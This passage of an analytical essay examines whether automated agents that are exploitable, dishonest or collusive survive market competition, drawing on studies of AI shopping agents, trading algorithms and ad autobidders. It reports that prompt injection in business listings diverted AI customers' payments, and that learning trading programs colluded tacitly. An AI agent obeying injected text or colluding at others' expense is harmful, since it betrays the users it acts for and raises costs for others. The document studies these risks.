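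Mistaken investors can also survive by bearing more risk. Suppose shares return 6 percentage points a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. Two investors have the same tolerance for risk. The first knows these figures and puts half their money in shares. The second thinks the standard deviation is only 14% and puts everything in shares. The second investor's wealth typically grows 1.5 percentage points faster a year, so after a century it is about 4.5 times the first's. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) showed in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* that "noise traders", who act on mistaken beliefs, can end up with most of the wealth. An AI trading agent that underestimated risk could attract capital in the same way, although its owner would have preferred a safer one.

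That model assumes that noise traders don't affect prices. In the earlier model in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990), they do, and their unpredictability protects them. Better-informed traders hold back because someone who bets against a mistaken crowd can lose a great deal if the crowd becomes even more mistaken.

Traders can also lose most of their money and still influence prices. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, simulated a market with one rational trader and one extreme pessimist over 400 periods. By period 100, the rational trader almost certainly owned nearly everything. Yet over a wide range of outcomes, the share price was still about five times as volatile as it would have been without the pessimist. The pessimist's remaining money was bet on unlikely disasters that matter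 a great deal to the price.

### Exploiters need someone to exploit

Even when exploited firms bear their own losses, selection may stop before it removes every exploitable agent. Suppose a seller's agent can probe each buyer's agent for weaknesses. Probing costs the seller $2 a deal and takes $10 from an exploitable agent, but nothing from a guarded one. Guarding costs the buyer $1 a deal.

Probing pays when more than 20% of buyers' agents are exploitable, and guarding pays when more than 10% of sellers' agents probe. The result is a cycle like the one between trusting agents, cheats and checkers. Under the replicator equation, the exploitable share circles around 20% and the probing share around 10% indefinitely, so exploitable agents never disappear.

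The same feedback can work through prices. Blume and Easley found that when firms grow by reinvesting profits, the resulting price changes can let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones.

### Who bears the loss?

If a company runs the buyer's agents and charges users a monthly subscription, leaving out the guard saves the company $1 a deal, and the $10 losses fall on its users. The exploitable design is more profitable for the company no matter how many sellers probe, so it replaces the guarded one. Every seller then has a reason to probe, and users lose $10 a deal.

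The table compares this with other ways of paying for an agent. In each case, the exploitable agent costs $1 less to run than a guarded agent but pays $110 for something the guarded agent would have bought for $100.

| How the deployer earns money | User loses | Deployer's profit changes by | Do other deployers copy the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys for itself | No separate user | −$9 | No |
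| Subscription | $10 | +$1, unless the user cancels | Yes, unless enough users cancel |
| 3% commission from the seller | $10 | +$1.30 | Yes |
| Fixed fee per purchase | $10 | +$1, plus fees on deals a guarded agent would refuse | Yes |
| 20% of what it saves the user | $8 | −$1 | No |

Charging users a share of the savings protects them only if someone can tell what a good agent would have paid. Otherwise, a seller could inflate the list price to make any purchase look like a saving.

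A deployer that earns a commission on what its agent sells for users has only a weak incentive to make the agent hold out for a higher price. At a 3% commission, if the agent accepts $90 for something it could have sold for $100, the user loses $10 and the deployer loses 30 cents. An agent that settles quickly will be more profitable for the deployer if bargaining longer costs more than 30 cents in computing or lost deals.

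Shahidi and colleagues expect that AI agents may be free and supported by advertising, bundled with phones or deliveries, or sold by subscription with extra fees for use. None of these arrangements makes the deployer share the user's loss on a bad deal. They also warn that a shopping platform's agent may steer users towards the options the platform prefers, in which case the deployer can profit from the user's loss.

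When users pay by subscription, whether exploitable agents disappear depends on how many users notice they were overcharged and cancel. If a cancelled subscription costs the company $60 in future profit, spending $1 a deal to guard against exploitation is worthwhile only if more than one in 60 overcharged users cancels.

### Users who did not notice

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market for second-hand goods among 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then traded for them without consulting them again. The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

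Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to rule out that some people noticed a difference. But participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, so they could compare much more easily than a real customer, who sees only one result.

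If subscribers behaved like these employees, a company could switch them to the weaker model, save on computing and lose few customers. But the employees were trading used goods with colleagues, and such goods have no obvious correct price. People buying a standard product might check what others had paid.

The employees' instructions mattered less than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively had also requested higher asking prices, and once the researchers controlled for this, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on prices.

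### What weaker bargainers lose

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. To measure the cost of a weak agent, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that all the pairs had completed.

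| Weak model | Price it paid as buyer, compared with DeepSeek-R1 | Price it got as seller, compared with DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1% | −14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.1% | −7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1% | −6.9% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the last column as lost earnings, but the figures are for sale prices, so the loss of profit would be proportionally larger. If an item costs 80 and normally sells for 100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit by 70%. Expensive property dominates these averages. All the models are also now old, so the gaps between current models may be quite different.

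Some agents made mistakes that a counterpart could exploit. Several buyers' agents with budgets above the retail price revealed their budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price higher than retail. Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, because their agents tended to accept the first price they could afford. The discounts for the largest and smallest budgets differed by almost nine percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

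The results also show that how a firm is paid could change which model spreads. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B closed more deals than average at every budget level, but at thin margins. GPT-4.1 made more than 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit. A merchant who keeps the profit would drop GPT-3.5, while a vendor who charges merchants per completed sale might keep it.

### A weakness that every design shares

Stronger models are harder to exploit in some ways but not in others. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay. Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about rivals in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, text disguised as instructions to the model that reads it.

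Prompt injection often diverted every payment when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the small models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all such manipulation, but it was among the worst at comparing offers, and in some tests it accepted the first offer it received every time. All the models favoured the first offer, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and in most cases they almost never chose the third.

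Taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm, so these percentages don't measure how much customers lost. But a seller who knew of the habit could reply instantly with a mediocre offer and win the sale. Other sellers would then copy the fast reply, spending money on speed that might have gone into better food or lower prices. Similarly, slow traders on stock exchanges can lose to fast ones.

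Selection among these models would not remove the habit, because all of them had it. A shopping service that switched from one to another would still have an agent that rarely waited for a second offer. Somebody would first have to build a patient agent, perhaps by adding a rule that it must collect three offers before it pays.

Searching more widely did not help either. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led some agents to contact less suitable businesses and accept their early offers.

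### Exploiting a program that learns

An agent that learns from experience can still be exploited, even though it can abandon a move that loses money. The no-regret programs in the section on pricing guarantee that, over time, no single fixed move would have done noticeably better. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an opponent can exploit many of these programs. The vulnerable ones are "mean-based", a group that includes several standard learning algorithms, and they nearly always choose the move with the best total record so far.

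In a version of the paper's example, an exploiter chooses between Top and Bottom, and a learning program chooses between Left, Middle and Right. Each cell lists the exploiter's earnings first, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the exploiter stuck to any fixed mix of Top and Bottom and the learner gave its best reply, the exploiter would earn at most zero on average. It does much better by changing its behaviour halfway through. Suppose the two play 1,000 rounds and the exploiter plays Top for the first 500. Left has the best record, so the learner plays Left and earns 50 in total. Playing Middle in those rounds would have lost it 500.

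The exploiter now switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 a round, and after about 50 rounds its record has fallen to zero, so the learner moves to Right. Middle is the best reply to Bottom and would earn 1 a round, but Middle's record is still far below zero and recovers only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds and earns nothing, while the exploiter earns 2 a round, or about 900 in all.

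The learner finishes with roughly zero, although it would have earned 450 by playing Middle instead of Right in those 450 rounds. An owner who only compared its record with repeating a single move would miss this, because always playing Left would have lost 450 and always playing Middle or Right would also have earned zero. By that test the learner did as well as it could, so the owner has no obvious reason to replace it.

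A stricter kind of program, called no-swap-regret, applies that check. For each move, it tests whether another move would have done better in the rounds where it made that one. Deng and colleagues prove that an exploiter cannot gain from such a program by switching midway. Ordinary no-regret programs are also safe if they have only two moves, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Most bargaining does not meet the second condition, since both sides lose when a deal falls through.

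Even against the stricter programs, an opponent can earn about as much as it would by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the program respond. That is often more than it would earn in a Nash outcome. The proofs don't apply directly to language-model agents, which don't follow such simple formulas, but they cover many simpler programs. These include some that learn how to bid, which an auctioneer could exploit in much the same way.

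## What does the record of algorithmic trading show?

Stock and futures exchanges are the oldest large markets in which programs compete with one another for money. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades, but programs now handle nearly all of them. The record covers many years and real losses, which no experiment with language-model agents can match. However, firms keep their methods secret, so researchers almost never learn how a program made its decisions, even when they can see what it traded and earned.

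### How trading programs spread

Trading firms can rarely copy a rival's successful program directly, because on most exchanges they can't tell which firm placed an order, whereas an online shop can at least read its rivals' prices and advertisements. Trading designs spread when programmers change jobs, when vendors sell the same software to many clients, and when academics publish patterns that would have made money in the past. Successful firms also trade larger amounts with the programs they already have.

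Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, note that firms guard their strategies as trade secrets and that employees often sign agreements not to join a rival or reveal what they know. Vendors, by contrast, want their designs to spread. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, point out that many AI trading systems use similar underlying models, which makes the systems more alike whether or not anyone intends it.

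The best studies of trading speed needed regulators' help to get data. Baron and colleagues used records from the Swedish financial regulator that identify the firm behind each trade, on condition that they kept the firms' names confidential. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, relied on a British law that let the regulator demand data from the London Stock Exchange. These records contain orders and trades but not the code behind them. In a presentation at a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) cited the lack of data as a reason to study AI traders through simulation.

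### Why rank matters more than speed

High-frequency traders use fast programs to make many small trades, often holding a position for less than a minute. Baron and colleagues studied 16 such firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. They recorded how soon a firm sent a new order after someone accepted one of its standing offers, and used the fastest 0.1% of these reactions to measure the firm's speed.

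| Speed rank that month | Estimated revenue per day (kronor) |
|---|---|
| Outside the five fastest | 10,894 |
| Second to fifth | 26,345 |
| Fastest | 50,984 |

Once the researchers accounted for how firms ranked by speed, a firm's absolute speed made no statistically significant difference to its revenue. The fastest firms earned more because they got to more of the profitable trades first. They didn't reliably earn more per krona traded.

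Suppose a trader is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when news raises their value to £10.05. Until the trader cancels the offer, the first program to accept it makes £50. The exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so a program whose message arrives two microseconds (millionths of a second) later gets nothing. If both programs become twice as fast, the same one still makes the £50.

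Ordinary trading data leave out failed attempts to trade, so they don't show which programs lost a race to trade first. Aquilina and colleagues instead used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts, for nine weeks in 2015. They counted 537 races a day for the average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds, and races made up about 22% of trading volume. An average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money for the winner if the shares were valued one second later. Across the world's stock markets, however, they estimated the total value of races at roughly $5 billion a year.

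Prizes of this kind can lead firms to spend more than they jointly gain. Suppose two equally fast firms share £100 a day from races, and a faster connection costs £20 a day. If only one firm buys it, that firm earns £80 and the other earns nothing. If both buy it, each earns £30 instead of the original £50. Each firm earns more by buying, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Buying isn't aggression in the sense used so far, because it raises the buyer's own profit.

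### Did speed spread?

Speed spread among the leading firms but not through the whole industry. Between 2010 and 2014, the reaction time of the fastest firm in the Swedish stocks fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10. The five fastest firms averaged more than 1,280 microseconds in 2010 but were nearly as fast as the leader by 2014. The average for all firms stayed at around 25,000 microseconds throughout.

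Payment by rank can explain this split. A firm in second place has a lot to gain from a small improvement, while a firm in tenth place could spend heavily and gain little because it only rises to sixth. Some firms may also have done well without racing, for instance by forecasting prices over longer periods.

Baron and colleagues found some evidence that speed itself raised earnings. The Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012. Three firms moved up the speed ranking after these upgrades and four moved down. Revenue rose more at the firms that moved up, though seven firms are a small sample.

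Unlike the top-ranked shops with risky sales agents, the leading trading firms did not owe their success to luck alone. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically about 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next. New firms entered, but they were slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. In its first month in a stock, a newcomer's chance of leaving on any given day was 1.4 percentage points higher than an established firm's. Total revenue did not fall over the five years, and a few firms continued to earn most of it.

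### Who pays for the races?

The traders who lose money in these races are those whose offers are out of date when a fast program accepts them. In London, six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading against outdated offers but had posted only 42% of the offers that were taken, while other traders had posted the remaining 58%.

Slower traders can stay in business by charging for the risk that faster ones will exploit their offers. A trader who posts offers earns the gap between their buying and selling prices. If fast programs exploit one offer in twenty, costing the trader £19, a gain of £1 on each of the other nineteen covers the loss. Aquilina and colleagues show in a model that slow traders can break even at the same gap that fast ones charge. An exploitable design can therefore survive, with ordinary investors paying for its losses through slightly worse prices.

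The cost per investor is small. Aquilina and colleagues estimate it at 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of trading outside the races, or 53 pence on £10,000. Baron and colleagues found that the revenue of all high-frequency traders in their sample came to between 0.11 and 0.43 basis points of everyone else's trading, about as much as a typical exchange fee.

Eric Budish and two co-authors proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval and processes them together at a single price. This would remove most of the reward for being first. With an interval of a tenth of a second, the trader in the earlier example would usually have time to cancel the offer at £10.00. If the trader didn't cancel, the two fast programs would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards £10.05 and give the trader most of the £50.

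With batch auctions, a lead of two microseconds would matter only if the news arrived in the last two microseconds of the interval, about one time in 50,000. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They based this figure on the measured size of the races, not on a trial of batch auctions, so it doesn't account for new strategies that firms might develop for the auctions.

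### Orders that nobody means to fill

Spoofing means placing orders that you intend to cancel before anyone accepts them, in order to mislead other traders. Suppose traders are bidding £10.00 for a share and asking £10.02. A spoofer bids for 1,000 shares at £10.00 and also offers 50,000 at £10.03. Other programs treat the huge offer as a sign that the price is about to fall, and one of them sells to the spoofer at £10.00. The spoofer cancels the huge offer, then does the same in reverse and sells the shares at £10.02, for a profit of £20. A program can repeat this hundreds of times a day.

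Spoofing is dishonest because the large order signals a willingness to trade that the spoofer doesn't have. It works only on traders who believe the signal. Traders who ignored large orders would be safe from spoofers, but they would also lose any information in genuine orders.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in American futures markets by name. Michael Coscia, an American trader, commissioned a program to do it and made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks in 2011. Regulators in the United States and Britain fined him in 2013, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison in 2016. If his firm had compared programs by profit at the end of 2011, it would have rated this one very highly.

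Spoofing went on at JPMorgan for about eight years. In 2020, the bank agreed to pay $920 million over its traders' conduct in the precious metals and US government bond markets. John Edmonds, a former trader at the bank, had pleaded guilty in 2018 and admitted that he learned the technique from more senior traders there. His account is unusually direct evidence that a dishonest practice spread by copying, though between people.

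The cases are a poor guide to what the average spoofer earns, because they cover only people whom the authorities caught, and JPMorgan's payment combined fines with compensation and repaid profits. They do show how long spoofers can profit before they are penalized. Even a fine of twice the gain won't deter a firm that cares only about money unless the firm thinks it is more likely than not to be caught. A person also has to weigh the risk of prison, which a program doesn't face.

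### Strategies that wear out

Some trading strategies lose their value because others copy them. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) examined patterns that academics had reported as predicting stock returns, and found that trading on them earned less after publication. Some of this decline would occur even if nobody read the research, because academics are more likely to publish patterns that looked strong by chance. The paper therefore also measured returns between the end of each study's data and its publication. Returns after publication were lower than in that period, which suggests that investors had started to use the patterns.

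Suppose a pattern returns 7% a year to the first dollar invested, and each additional $1 billion lowers the return by one percentage point. Investors can earn 2% elsewhere.

| Money following the pattern | Yearly return | Total gain over investing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6% | $40 million |
| $2.5 billion | 4.5% | $62.5 million |
| $4 billion | 3% | $40 million |
| $5 billion | 2% | nothing |

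Investors keep adding money as long as the pattern returns more than 2%, so as a group they end up with no extra gain. Anyone who judges the pattern by its record may also invest too late. For ten years, with $1 billion invested, the pattern returned 6%, but the investor who brings the total to $5 billion will earn 2%. Long records helped to separate skill from luck among the online shops, but they can mislead when the number of users has changed.

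Copying also makes funds vulnerable to each other's troubles. In August 2007, several funds that used computer models to choose stocks lost large amounts within a few days. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suspected that one or more large funds had sold their holdings in a hurry. This would have pushed prices against every other fund with similar positions and led some of those funds to sell as well.

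Borrowing can turn a modest loss into such a chain of sales. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own, borrows $300 million and holds $400 million in shares. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund loses $20 million and has $80 million of its own left. To keep its holdings at four times its own money, it has to sell $60 million, reducing them from $380 million to $320 million. If ten other funds hold the same shares with the same borrowing, they all have to sell at once, and the price falls again.

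None of these funds would find the danger by testing its strategy on past prices, because the danger comes from how many others use the same strategy. AI traders may add to the problem, because those that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that an exchange can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, as long as their mistakes are independent.

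### Markets as ecologies

The physicist Doyne Farmer has compared trading strategies to species, with the money invested in each strategy as its population. In *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2021), Maarten Scholl, Anisoara Calinescu and Farmer modelled a market with three kinds of trader. Value investors buy what seems cheap, trend followers buy what has been rising, and noise traders trade for unrelated reasons. A strategy's return depended strongly on how much money was invested in each of the three.

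As with the hard and soft bargainers, there may therefore be no trading program that is always best. A trend follower can profit while other trend followers are still entering the market, but their buying can push prices so high that value investors profit next.

*FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds language-model traders to an artificial market of this kind. The market has 20 types of trader, including simple rules, forecasting networks, programs that learn by trial and error, and agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed. They trade with each other, so their orders set the price. Each type's share changes according to a version of the replicator equation that uses the type's estimated long-run value. Random experimentation and outside shocks also affect the shares.

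The researchers ran each version 128 times. When they injected very good news, the leading type became less dominant and the market more varied. Very bad news had the opposite effect, and language-model traders came to dominate. In a version that used real news from 7 July 2025, two forecasting networks did best, while most types lost money, including ReAct, a language-model design that had done well after the bad news.

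The winning network gained 674% in that single day, despite falling 79% from its peak at one point. Real stock markets don't work like this, so *FinEvo* is better evidence that rankings depend on conditions and competitors than evidence of which traders would win on a real exchange.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Programs that trade on the same information can also raise their profits by competing less. Suppose two traders both know that an asset is worth $1.20 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price by one cent. In the Nash outcome, each buys 40 units. The price rises by 80 cents, so each makes 40 cents a unit, or $16. If each bought only 30, the price would rise by 60 cents and each would make $18. If one bought 45 while the other stayed at 30, the first would make $20.25 and the second $13.50. The two sellers who could collude by limiting their output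 face the same incentives.

Dou and colleagues tested whether Q-learning programs would learn this kind of restraint. In their simulated market, two programs have access to an asset's true value, and other investors trade without using it. A market maker sets the price but sees only the total of the programs' orders and random orders. The programs store the previous period's price and value but cannot communicate. Across a wide range of conditions, they earned more than they would have in the Nash outcome, for two different reasons.

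When there was little random trading, the price was a fairly good indicator of whether somebody had traded too much, and the programs colluded through punishment. The researchers forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. It gained and the other lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The punishment was weaker in the period after that, and then both returned to restrained trading. Very small price movements set off no response. Profits were about 10% above the Nash level, or roughly three quarters of the way to full collusion. This extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory.

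When random trading was heavy, the price revealed too little for punishment to work, but the programs still traded cautiously because they had learned to undervalue aggressive orders. Suppose an aggressive order gains $25 or loses $15 with equal odds, for an average of $5, and a cautious one always earns $4. A program that loses $15 on its first aggressive order gives such orders a low value and mostly avoids them, so it gets too few results to correct that value. A program that gains $25 keeps placing them, and later results correct its overestimate, so overestimates don't last as long as underestimates.

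A trading program that learns from its own losses abandons a risky order after an unlucky trade. Copying the top earner has the opposite bias, and among the online shops it spread a risky agent that had a lucky month. If owners copy the biggest winners while programs learn from their own losses, a market could be pushed toward more risk and less risk at once.

When the researchers forced one program in the noisy market to trade more aggressively, it again gained at the other's expense, but this time neither program changed its behaviour afterwards. A little more random trading weakens collusion by punishment, while heavier random trading strengthens the learning bias. Both kinds of restraint make prices less accurate and trading more expensive for others, and both weaken as the number of informed traders grows.

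Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs have none. The definition used here requires a response to rivals but no agreement, so it covers the programs that punish each other but not the programs with biased learning, which don't respond to rivals. A regulator who looked for punishment in trading records would miss the restraint of the programs with biased learning.

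### Would restrained traders last?

A firm that installed a better program could exploit traders with biased learning, since nobody would punish it. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues argue that firms are unlikely to do this, because rivals would respond with better programs of their own and everyone would lose the extra profit.

The speed race weakens that argument, because firms bought faster connections even though their rivals could buy them too. In the two-trader example, a firm that breaks ranks gains $2.25 a period until its rival catches up, then earns $2 less than it did before. Over two years, the firm comes out ahead if its rival takes more than about eleven months to catch up. Punishment is a much stronger protection because it comes in the next period.

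Real firms might not reach either outcome. The simulated programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which would take about five and a half hours to 19 months at one trade every millisecond, day and night. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train such programs in artificial markets first. Collusion that depends on punishment might not persist on a real exchange, because Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs did badly with new partners. Learned avoidance of large orders could persist more easily, because it doesn't depend on who the partner is.

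Goldstein has also described later simulations in which programs that plan further ahead buy together until they create a bubble, then sell together and cause a crash. He adds that early theoretical work suggests people may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

Dou and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has warned of AI collusion, and that its former chair, Gary Gensler, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. Their own evidence comes entirely from simulations. A regulator with access to traders' identities could look for similar behavior in real markets, such as one firm's unusually large order followed by a brief burst of aggressive trading by its rivals.

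### Grading the dispositions

In the table, "observed" refers to real markets or admissions in court.

| Behaviour | Grade | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting faster than rivals | Observed to pay, and to spread among the leading firms | It pays by rank, so most copies earn little |
| Spoofing, a form of dishonesty | Observed to pay before penalties, and to spread inside a bank | Only the cases that authorities caught |
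| Leaving outdated offers open, a form of exploitability | Observed to persist | Nobody has measured whether it is spreading |
| Collusion through punishment | Only simulated | Nobody outside the firms can inspect their programs |
| Restraint through biased learning | Only simulated | It leaves no pattern of punishment to look for |
| Aggression that costs the aggressor profit | Only simulated, as punishment | Revenue records don't show what a firm gave up |

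## What does the record of automated ad bidding show?

Programs also compete in online ad auctions. An advertiser often gets its bidding program from the company that sells the ads, so a design can spread without anyone copying a rival.

When someone opens a web page, their browser asks an ad exchange to fill each ad space. The exchange collects bids from companies that act for advertisers, picks a winner and shows its ad within milliseconds. A large exchange runs hundreds of billions of these auctions a day, according to Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021) in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*. Search engines hold similar auctions for the ads next to their results.

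The highest bidder normally wins, and pays the second-highest bid in a second-price auction or its own bid in a first-price auction. Suppose an ad is worth $10 to a shop and the best rival bid is $6. In a second-price auction, a bid of $10 wins and leaves a profit of $4. A bid of $8 would leave the same profit but would lose if the rival bid $9, so the shop should bid its full value. In a first-price auction, a bid of $10 would leave no profit, while a bid of $7 would leave $3. Bidding less than the full value is called shading.

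An autobidder sets bids for an advertiser that has chosen a goal and some limits. Suppose a click is worth $2 to the advertiser, and the autobidder predicts a 1% chance that a viewer will click. Showing that viewer the ad is worth 2 cents. If bidding at full value would use up the day's budget by noon, the autobidder might multiply all its bids by 0.7 and bid 1.4 cents. Many advertisers set a target return instead, such as four dollars of sales for each dollar spent. The autobidder then buys as much advertising as it can without missing the target.

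*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024) notes that advertising platforms own some autobidders and independent companies own others. When a platform updates its autobidder, the bids of every advertiser that uses it can change at the same time.

General-purpose language models are not yet good substitutes for automated bidding programs. Li (2026) reports in *LBM* that the models lack specialised knowledge of bidding and struggle to choose precise bids. The system Li describes, from the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, uses one model to reason about the situation and another to choose the action.

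### What a target return leaves out

Target returns are popular partly because they are easy to check, according to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026). But an autobidder can meet its target and still waste money. Suppose two advertisers compete for two ads in second-price auctions. The first ad is worth $100 to advertiser A and nothing to B. The second is worth $10 to A and $100 to B. A's autobidder tries to get as much value as possible while averaging at least $1 of value per $1 spent.

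| | A's autobidder maximises profit | A's autobidder follows the target |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the second ad | B | A |
| Value A receives | $100 | $110 |
| A's spending | $0 | $100 |
| A's profit | $100 | $10 |
| B's profit | $90 | $0 |
| Platform's revenue | $10 | $100 |

A gets the first ad for free because nobody else wants it. A can then pay $100 for a second ad that is worth $10 to A and still meet its target. B can't stop this without paying more than the ad is worth to B. The total value of the ads to the advertisers who win them falls from $200 to $110.

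*Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) cites a proof that automated bidding in second-price auctions can lose half of the value in the worst case. These auctions lose nothing when bidders maximise profit. For first-price auctions, the results depend on the assumptions. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (2023) cites the same worst case of one half, while *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites a result with no loss under return targets. None of these results measures how much real auctions lose.

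A's autobidder meets the definition of aggression because it gives up $90 of profit and costs B $90. The aggression is a correlated trait that comes from the target, and A's owner might never notice it. If a dashboard showed only sales and whether the autobidder had met its target, this design would look better than one that maximised profit, so other advertisers might adopt it too.

### Bidders that belong to the seller

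The platform gains the most in this example, since its revenue rises tenfold. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a platform's autobidder pursues the advertiser's goal while the platform also optimises its own revenue. Part of that is keeping users interested, which can also help advertisers, but the platform has less reason than advertisers do to make sure they don't overpay.

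In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) expect other companies to offer a better autobidder if the platform's own doesn't serve advertisers well. This requires advertisers to notice that the other autobidder is better. The other companies also need fair access to the auctions, which was a central issue in the American case over Google's advertising technology.

Google runs an ad exchange, as well as the software that websites use to sell ad space and the tools that advertisers use to buy it. A court found that Google had unlawfully tied its exchange to its software for websites and manipulated auctions to favour its own business (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). The government wanted a break-up, but in September 2026 the judge ordered changes to the system instead (ABC News, 2026, *Judge orders changes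 to Google's digital ads business*).

For six years, Google must let rival exchanges work with its software for websites on the same terms as its own exchange. AdWords, its most popular buying tool, may send bids to Google's own exchange only when advertisers' instructions about returns call for it. The judge did not impose data-sharing or compatibility requirements on DV360, Google's tool for large advertisers. According to Montoya, the court's memorandum suggests that websites were harmed most. The case is therefore better evidence that Google gave itself an unfair advantage in the auctions than that its autobidders made advertisers overpay.

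### When full-value bids stopped paying

Bidding the full value is safe in a second-price auction only if the seller follows the rules. Websites often saw a large gap between the two highest bids, sometimes as much as 70%, and exchanges began to adjust minimum prices automatically to capture some of the difference. Goke and colleagues report that some advertisers suspected exchanges of setting these minimums after the bids had arrived. A seller who did this could charge the shop $9.90 for its $10 ad, even though the best rival bid was $6. These suspicions helped push the industry towards first-price auctions, and Google announced its switch in 2019.

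After the switch, what had been the best way to bid could never make a profit. Suppose two advertisers compete for many ads, and each ad is worth a random amount between $0 and $10 to each of them.

| Rule and bids | Average price | Average profit per bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, both bid full value | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| First-price, both bid full value | $6.67 | $0 |
| First-price, both bid half their value | $3.33 | $1.67 |

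Prices double immediately after the switch and return to their old level once both advertisers shade their bids. An advertiser who starts shading alone earns $0.83 per auction, while the other still earns nothing. Shading is therefore profitable however rare it is, so it can spread without first reaching a minimum share of advertisers. Unlike hard bargaining, it also becomes more profitable as it spreads.

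Goke and colleagues looked for this pattern in data from Xandr, an exchange where groups of websites switched at four different times. They compared prices on websites that had switched with prices on those that had not yet done so. They also used a second method that gave more weight to websites whose earlier prices had followed a similar path.

| Date of switch | Initial price rise, first method | Initial price rise, second method | When the rise faded |
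|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 73% | 43% | Not within about two months |
| September 2019 | 34% | 25% | After about two months |
| April 2020 | 41% | 25% | After one month (first method) or 15 weeks (second method) |
| June 2020 | 63% | Not significant | After about one month (first method) |

The initial jump is better established than the fall. In some versions of the analysis, prices rose again later. The last switch also involved only one website. The data contain only average prices for the ads that sold, so the paper infers shading from prices. It also cites a study of another platform that had data on individual bids. That study found that about half of the ads it examined still had bids with too little shading three months after a switch.

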